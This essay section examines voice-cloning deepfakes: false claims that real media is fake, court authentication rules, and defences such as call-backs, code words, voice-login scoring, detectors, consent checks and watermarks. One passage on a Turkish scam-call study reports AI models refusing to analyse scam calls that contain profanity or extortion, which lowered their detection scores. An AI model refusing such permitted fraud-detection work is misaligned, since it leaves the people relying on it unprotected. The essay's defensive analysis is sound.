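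### Calling real footage fake in the Ukraine war

In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023), Twomey, Ching and colleagues looked for this kind of doubt in tweets from the first seven months of 2022. They collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine, and analysed 1,231 after removing duplicates, bare news links and other unsuitable material. Sixty tweets called real media fake, while 11 correctly exposed a deepfake. Another 85 expressed a loss of trust in footage from the war.

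The researchers noticed only two cases in which someone called real footage of fighting a deepfake, though they had deliberately limited their exposure to combat videos. Doubters often targeted a video of Vladimir Putin in which a flaw in the picture made his hand seem to pass through a microphone. The search picked up only tweets containing the word "deepfake", so these numbers don't measure how common such doubts were among people following the war. They also cover video, not audio.

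One finding about Ukrainian government videos bears directly on demonstrating deepfakes to the public. The government had published a computer-generated film of Paris under attack and a deepfake in which Putin described Russian war crimes. Both were obviously artificial, and many users liked the deepfake. But in 15 tweets, users said they distrusted Ukraine's other material because a government able to make such films could also have faked its evidence. Twomey and colleagues advise organisations that depend on public trust not to use deepfakes in their messages.

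Fifteen tweets are not much to base this on, and a government at war has an obvious motive to fake evidence, which a reporter cloning her own voice lacks. A demonstration can also go wrong if people later take the fake as real. In March 2024 a member of the Sudanese public made a fake recording of Dagalo plotting with civilian politicians. According to Mohamed, people and national television later shared it as authentic, despite a statement that AI had generated it.

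### Voice recordings in court

Courts, unlike voters, cannot suspend judgement, because they have to decide whether a jury may hear a recording. In US federal courts, the side offering a recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, which is a low bar. The National Law Review lists the traditional methods of authentication as testimony from a witness with knowledge, comparison with a genuine item, and distinctive characteristics. For a voice, the witness can be anyone who has heard the person speak and recognises them on the recording. If the judge admits the recording, the jury decides whether to believe it.

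The experiment by Barrington and colleagues showed that recognising a voice is weak proof that a recording is not a good clone. The rules still favour the side with the recording. In most federal courtrooms, a challenge fails if the opponent only says "deepfake", according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, an account of a survey of judges from March 2026.

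Courts have also limited attempts to spread general doubt about evidence. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show jurors how easily someone can fake a text message. An appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal because nothing connected the demonstration with Peterson's case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court overturned a judgment because a defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The demonstration in *Peterson* would have taught jurors much the same lesson as public demonstrations do, and the judges thought it would confuse them, but judges cannot exclude demonstrations that jurors have already seen at home.

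The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which prepares changes to the federal rules, cites both cases in a report from May. It has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for alleged deepfakes. A party that challenges a recording would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The side offering the recording would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from someone who recognises the voice would ordinarily no longer be enough, because that person may honestly mistake a deepfake for the real voice.

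The committee decided in May not to propose the rule for now. Few courts have dealt with deepfakes, and only 15 judges in the survey reported doing so. The committee wants to keep a finished draft ready in case that changes. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from a lawyers' group, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all. The draft would still need to go out for public comment before taking effect, so the old standard applies in late 2026.

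The draft's opening requirement would stop most casual denials, but it could be hard on a defendant who really is the victim of a forgery. He might need an expert to show that the voice is cloned, and he might not be able to afford one, while a richer defendant could. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which deals with the International Criminal Court, points out that a commander who claims his voice was cloned can delay the case and force the other side into an expensive dispute between experts, even if he doesn't convince the judges.

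### An old excuse

People falsely denied recordings long before voice cloning worked well. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed tapes of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. The retired federal judge Paul Grimm, who helped to propose an early version of Rule 901(c), accepts that fake evidence is old, but says in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that more people can now produce it convincingly. That made it easier for Ardol than for Fouts to suggest a plausible forger, who would need only a laptop rather than a sound studio.

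Even so, the excuse often fails. It did little against video in the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, and it failed with nearly everyone whose reply to Ardol Mohamed counted. I find this fairly reassuring when the recording is clear and listeners have no wish to believe the politician, but less so for a noisy clip of a popular leader, which nobody seems to have tested.

Public awareness of voice cloning makes true denials more credible as well as false ones, so keeping people ignorant of it would not solve the problem either. Voters who had never heard of voice cloning would have had little reason to believe Michal Šimečka when he said that the Slovak recording of him was fake. Which effect matters more depends partly on how many disputed recordings are real, and I know of no reliable count.

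It is also late to worry about telling people that deepfakes exist. By November 2022, 92% of the participants in one of the experiments had already heard of them, so a liar can expect most of his audience to know that recordings can be faked. The content of a demonstration probably matters more now than whether one takes place. Telling people that they can no longer trust any recording would repeat the liar's argument. A demonstrator could instead show how analysts compared the Tamil Nadu clips with genuine speeches, and why they reached a firm conclusion about one clip but not the other.

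## Checks that do not depend on the ear

A mother who gets a frightening call in her daughter's voice can hang up and call her daughter, without having to judge whether the voice is real. Companies and banks can likewise ask for proof beyond a voice, and software can look for traces of cloning that people don't hear. Each of these checks proves something narrower than the speaker's identity, and criminals can prepare for most of them.

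### Calling back

The mother can check the story by calling her daughter on the number she saved years ago. An incoming call can display a false number, as Steve Kramer's robocalls did, but an outgoing call normally reaches the phone that number belongs to. If the daughter answers, she is almost certainly not in jail or held by a cartel. To defeat this check, criminals would have to steal her phone or take over her number, which is harder than copying her voice. The mother has to use her own record of the number, because one that the caller supplies may lead to an accomplice.

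A call to the real daughter exposed the fraud against both Sharon Brightwell and Deborah Del Mastro, but only after each had paid. Arshad reports that Del Mastro followed the caller's orders for five hours and wired money from several places before she made that call. The man had told her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and made her leave the house at once. Such orders keep a victim from checking the story. Judging from how the scam works, a family that has agreed in advance always to hang up and call back is probably safer than one that leaves the decision to a frightened person. The two cases show that calling back can reveal the truth, but not how many people under such pressure would do it.

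The check takes a few minutes and causes some worry, which is minor compared with the money at stake. Its main weakness is that the daughter may not answer. She could be asleep or in a meeting, and the caller may already have said that the police took her phone. An unanswered call proves nothing either way, so the mother then needs to reach someone else who would know, such as her daughter's employer or partner, or the jail on its published number.

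Calling back also works against a human mimic. In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, only 12% of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, although some victims may not have known that one was used. The survey found no difference between age groups in how often people fell victim, so the rule is useful for the whole family, not just grandparents.

### Code words

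Kimberly Hyun, the marketing professor Arshad interviewed, recommends that a mother and daughter agree on a code word that only they know. The daughter can still say the word if she really has lost her phone and can't answer a call to it. Software can't extract the word from a recording of her voice unless she said it in the recording.

A family can agree on a secret word in one conversation, but both people on the call have to remember it, perhaps years later and in a panic. A real daughter might forget the word, so her mother should try another check before refusing to help. The word is also easy to guess if it is a pet's name that appears all over the family's social media.

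A criminal may avoid the test. Del Mastro heard only a recording of her daughter, so there was nobody to ask. She could have insisted on speaking to her daughter, but a mother who believes a kidnapper is listening may not dare. Hyun's recommendation is an expert's opinion and doesn't come from a trial, and her research on how familiar voices disarm people doesn't measure how much money code words save.

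### A second person for payments

Companies can require two people to approve a large payment, one of whom must first confirm the request through a contact already on file. According to Arshad, the employee at Arup in Hong Kong first took the message for a phishing attempt, but dropped his doubts because the other people in the video conference looked and sounded like colleagues. He had relied on evidence that the criminals supplied. If a colleague had been required to call the finance chief in Britain before releasing the money, that colleague could have discovered the fraud at any of the 15 transfers.

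The benefit depends on whether the second person really checks. Suppose a convincing request fools one employee in ten. If two employees judge it independently, it fools both only once in 100 attempts. But suppose the second person simply trusts the first 80% of the time and makes an independent judgement otherwise. The chance that the payment goes through is then

$$0.1\times(0.8+0.2\times0.1)=0.082$$

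so the rule has reduced it only from 10% to about 8%. A call to the supposed requester makes the second approval much more independent, because the answer doesn't depend on how convincing the original message was.

The rule takes time and can annoy executives, but it has to apply to them too, and to urgent or confidential deals. Even one person can do better by checking facts instead of judging the voice. In 2019, the British chief executive refused a second payment because the reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number.

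### Voice login at the bank

Some banks let callers log in by voice. When a customer enrols, the software turns a recording of her speech into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that cloning systems use to represent a speaker. On each later call, it computes a new embedding and compares the two. A common measure of how similar two embeddings $a$ and $b$ are is

$$s=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

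which is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower the more they differ. The bank accepts the caller if $s$ is above a threshold.

Voice matching works fairly well against other people's natural voices. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard matching system for the latest in a series of international contests on detecting fake speech. When set to reject about 5% of genuine speakers, the system also accepted about 5% of other people speaking naturally. It did much worse against clones. Voice matching depends on nobody else being able to produce speech with an embedding so close to the customer's, but many cloning systems start from her embedding and generate speech to fit it. An attacker can then use a filter called Malacopula to bring the finished clone's embedding even closer to hers.

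A bank can combine voice matching with software that looks for signs of synthetic speech. The contest scored such combinations on a scale where lower is better and accepting every caller scores 1. It assumed that one attempt in 20 used a clone, and that accepting an impostor did ten times as much harm as rejecting the right speaker. Voice matching alone scored 0.69. The best combined system scored 0.28 when teams were limited to a restricted set of training data, and 0.08 when they could also use outside data and models. Adding a detector makes voice login much safer, at least against the kinds of fakes in the contest.

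ValidSoft, which sells voice authentication, called OpenAI's 2024 advice to phase out voice login "misguided and incorrect". The company has an obvious interest, but a bank that drops voice login does need a better replacement, and criminals can steal passwords and answers to security questions.

CX Today's *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication* describes a study by Pindrop, a company that sells security for call centres. The study found that fraudsters were already using synthetic voices to get through automated telephone checks, and had changed customers' email and home addresses. After changing an address, a criminal may be able to receive the one-time passwords meant for the customer. In that case, the password is no stronger a check than the voice check that protects the contact details.

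Santander and Halifax still defended voice login after OpenAI's advice and Shari Vahl's tests, but two banks don't show how far the industry has moved. A bank that keeps voice login can at least limit what callers can do with it. For example, it could let them hear their balance but require confirmation in its app before they add a payee or change an address.

### How detection software decides

Developers train a detector on recordings they know to be real or fake. One part of the software measures features of the sound, and another combines them into a score. King (2026) notes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that all current detectors work this way. Developers build many of the best ones by taking a large network that has already learned the patterns of ordinary speech from real recordings and training it further on fakes.

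The user has to choose a score above which the software calls a clip fake. A strict threshold misses more fakes, and a loose one flags more real speech. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, or EER, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistakes are equally common. In terms of the hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$, this is where

$$1-H=F$$

With an EER of 5%, a detector that hears 1,000 fake and 1,000 real clips misses 50 fakes and flags 50 real clips.

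Most of the calls this detector flags would still be genuine, because real calls are far more common than fakes. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 use a clone. At this threshold the detector catches 95 clones but also flags 4,995 honest customers, so only about one flagged call in 54 is a clone. Listeners like those in Müller and Choong's game would do far worse, with only one clone in 500 flagged calls. If the bank chose a stricter threshold that flagged only one honest customer in 1,000, the detector would still catch about 58% of the clones in the simple bell-curve model, and more than a third of the flagged calls would be clones.

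How a bank should handle a flagged call depends on these numbers. It can reasonably ask 5% of its customers for further proof of identity, but it can't block that many. A broadcaster that relies on a detector to declare a politician's recording fake takes a greater risk, because a mistake would support a false denial.

### New fakes and hidden thresholds

Wang and colleagues designed the ASVspoof 5 contest to be harder than earlier tests. It used speech from almost 2,000 people, recorded on their own equipment instead of in a studio. Contributors to the dataset tuned many of the fakes to fool detectors, and none of the 16 methods used to make the final test's fakes appeared in the training data. Two well-known detectors that did well in earlier contests had EERs of 29% and 36%. The best team restricted to the contest's own training data reached 8.6%, and the best team that used outside data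 reached 2.6%.

The full evaluation *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) found that the fakes that sound best are not always the hardest for software to detect. For teams with restricted training data, the hardest fakes came from MaryTTS, an older program that stitches together recorded fragments, while two modern cloning systems were among the easiest. When teams could train on outside data, MaryTTS was also among the easiest. Detectors look for traces of the way a program generates sound, and a crude program can leave traces that the detectors have not learned to recognise.

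The contest also revealed a weakness that the EER does not show. Researchers compute the EER after the test, using the right answers to find the threshold at which the two error rates are equal, but a bank has to choose its threshold in advance. At the threshold the organisers had set beforehand, the winning entry with outside data accepted every clip as real, because its scores ran from 0 to 1 and the threshold was meant for a different scale. A simple conversion of the scores greatly improved its decisions. The third-placed team had adjusted its scores properly and did well without a conversion. The fault is easy to fix, but a buyer who looks only at the EER would not notice it.

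Small changes to the cloning software can also defeat a detector. King describes an experiment in which researchers changed details such as the random numbers used to generate the speech, and some detectors then failed on fakes from systems they had already encountered. He thinks developers can probably make detectors robust to such changes. Someone who uses an unmodified commercial service is easier to catch, since developers can train detectors on its output. Building a substantially new model takes expertise and perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, so detection is more useful against a casual forger than against a well-funded one.

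This partly reverses the pattern for human listeners, who found commercial clones the hardest to recognise. Software can learn the traces a popular product leaves in its audio, even if the voices sound perfect.

### From the laboratory to the telephone

Two groups at Wuhan University tested the same detector design under increasingly realistic conditions. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained it on an older laboratory collection and then tested it on clips of public figures from social media. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) played real and fake speech through Zoom, WeChat, Telegram and four other calling services, and recorded what arrived at the other end.

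The table also gives an approximate sensitivity, $d'=2z(1-\text{EER})$, for comparison with human listeners. The players of the 2026 game had a $d'$ of 0.92, which corresponds to an EER of about 32%.

| What the detector judged | EER | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: laboratory test clips | 0.15% | 5.9 |
| Li and colleagues: English clips of public figures | 7.25% | 2.9 |
| Li and colleagues: social media clips in 14 languages | 49.40% | 0.0 |
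| Xue and colleagues: clean clips | 5.42% | 3.2 |
| Xue and colleagues: clips sent through calling services | 13.79% | 2.2 |
| Xue and colleagues: calling services, after special training | 6.77% | 3.0 |

A detector that was almost perfect in the laboratory did about as well as chance on the multilingual clips. Unfamiliar languages, newer cloning software and the compression that social networks apply could all have contributed. Some labels may also have been wrong. Li and colleagues counted certain clips as fake because the words were clearly out of character for the speaker, though they checked these clips against other sources and left out doubtful ones. Training the same design on celebrity speech recorded in everyday conditions lowered its EER to 27.65%, which is still far too high for a bank.

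Calling services make fake speech harder to detect because their software is designed to make speech easy to understand. It suppresses noise, cancels echoes and compresses the sound, which can erase the tiny irregularities that a detector needs. Xue and colleagues found that the features of whole speech sounds, such as a vowel, survived better than those of very short slices. They therefore gave the detector pairs of recordings, from before and after the call, and trained it to represent each speech sound the same way in both. This removed most of the loss in detection performance. Detectors trained on existing public collections performed badly on the researchers' full set of clips, with EERs between 34% and 50%.

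*Teffic-Audio* (2026), a report from the Amphion Team, describes a much more accurate detector, with an overall EER of 1.45% on 14 public test collections, the lowest of any public system on that leaderboard. The team achieved this mainly with more varied training data, which fits the finding that a detector's training matters as much as its design. The result doesn't guarantee the same accuracy in practice, because developers can adjust their systems to do well on public tests, a criminal may use software that no test includes, and the call may come over a bad telephone line.

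Ordinary telephone audio is also difficult for detectors because many calls carry only the lower part of the speech spectrum, which removes any evidence in the higher frequencies. In ASVspoof 5, this narrow-band audio was harder to judge than wider-band audio. The hardest recordings had passed through Encodec, a compression program based on a neural network. Many voice-cloning systems generate sound with similar programs, and King warns that telephone and video services may adopt them for ordinary calls. Real voices would then carry some of the traces that detectors now associate with fakes.

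*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) calls for detectors that work during a call, and for tests on audio with realistic telephone distortion. It also suggests comparing the caller's voice with genuine recordings of the person they claim to be, rather than only checking whether the speech is synthetic. This comparison might catch a clone that sounds human but lacks some of that person's speech habits.

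Researchers have begun to collect suitable data. For *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), they fed fake speech directly into real telephone calls or played it through a loudspeaker, and removed silences so that a detector could not use them as a shortcut.

Software can also ignore the voice and judge what the caller says. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) tested seven AI models on 100 calls, using the F1 score, which combines the share of scams caught with the share of alarms that were right and has a maximum of 1. The models averaged 0.995 on corrected transcripts, 0.992 on uncorrected transcripts and 0.969 on the audio itself. The audio score was lower mostly because some models refused to process calls with profanity, extortion or a fake police officer, and each refusal counted as a missed scam.

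A hundred calls are too few to establish how often such software would raise false alarms about genuine calls, such as one from a daughter who really needs money. But the approach would work equally well against a voice clone, a human mimic or a scammer posing as a lawyer in his own voice. It would also reduce privacy, because a program would have to listen to people's calls.

### Consent before cloning

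Makers of cloning software can try to prevent misuse before anyone receives a call. Before its software copies a voice from a recording, OpenAI requires a second recording in which the speaker reads a fixed sentence beginning "I am the owner of this voice and I consent". The system rejects this recording if the speaker departs from the script or the voice doesn't match the sample. Someone who has only a video of Brightwell's daughter can't supply the second recording.

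But this check also relies on voice matching. A forger could have another company's software read the consent sentence in the daughter's voice, and OpenAI would have to detect the fake. Few forgers would bother, since anyone who has a good clone doesn't need a second one. The check is therefore more likely to send criminals to a less careful supplier than to stop them.

In March 2025, Consumer Reports found that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio. According to Arshad, these companies only asked users to tick a box saying that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had made cloning without consent harder. A ticked box may give a company grounds to close an account later, but it does not prove that the speaker consented.

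OpenAI has also proposed a "no-go voice list" that would block clones too similar to the voices of prominent people. Such a list could have stopped the copy of Joe Biden's voice in the New Hampshire robocall if the software's maker had used one. It would not help private citizens, whose voices would not be on it.

People can also try to protect recordings before they publish them. King describes RW-VoiceShield, which makes small changes to a recording that substantially reduce how well a voice conversion system can copy the speaker. It is unclear whether one such change could work against every cloning system, and the method does not protect recordings that are already online.

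### Watermarks and signatures

A watermark is a pattern that a company hides in the audio its software generates. Listeners don't notice it, but a matching program can find it. One such method, WavMark, uses a neural network trained to make the pattern survive compression, added noise and filtering. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a particular kind of software produced the clip, and false alarms are much less likely than with a program that looks for accidental flaws.

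The absence of a watermark proves very little. Someone may have processed the audio until the watermark was unreadable, or used software that never added one. King points out that a "good actor", such as a company that dubs videos, adds watermarks. Anyone who runs a free model on their own computer can leave them out. Watermarks can still help investigators trace the customer of a commercial service, and they may deter people who don't know how to avoid them.

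The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to give the output a machine-readable mark, as far as this is technically feasible. People who use AI professionally to create a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market. The law can make labels more common on advertisements and dubbed films, but not on fraudulent calls.

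A different approach is to mark real recordings. Sun and colleagues recommend provenance records and digital signatures alongside detection. A recorder or broadcaster computes a short code from the contents of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't prove that the sound was real, because someone could play a clone into a recorder that signs everything it records. It also stops matching if a website compresses the file again, unless the website adds a new signed record of the change.

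Signatures could be useful for speeches and interviews, whose publishers want the public to trust the recordings. They are little help with a telephone call, which comes without a signed file, or with a leak like the supposed conversation between Michal Šimečka and Monika Tódová. People who secretly record a politician may have good reason not to sign the recording, so voters can't use a missing signature to tell whether a leak is genuine.
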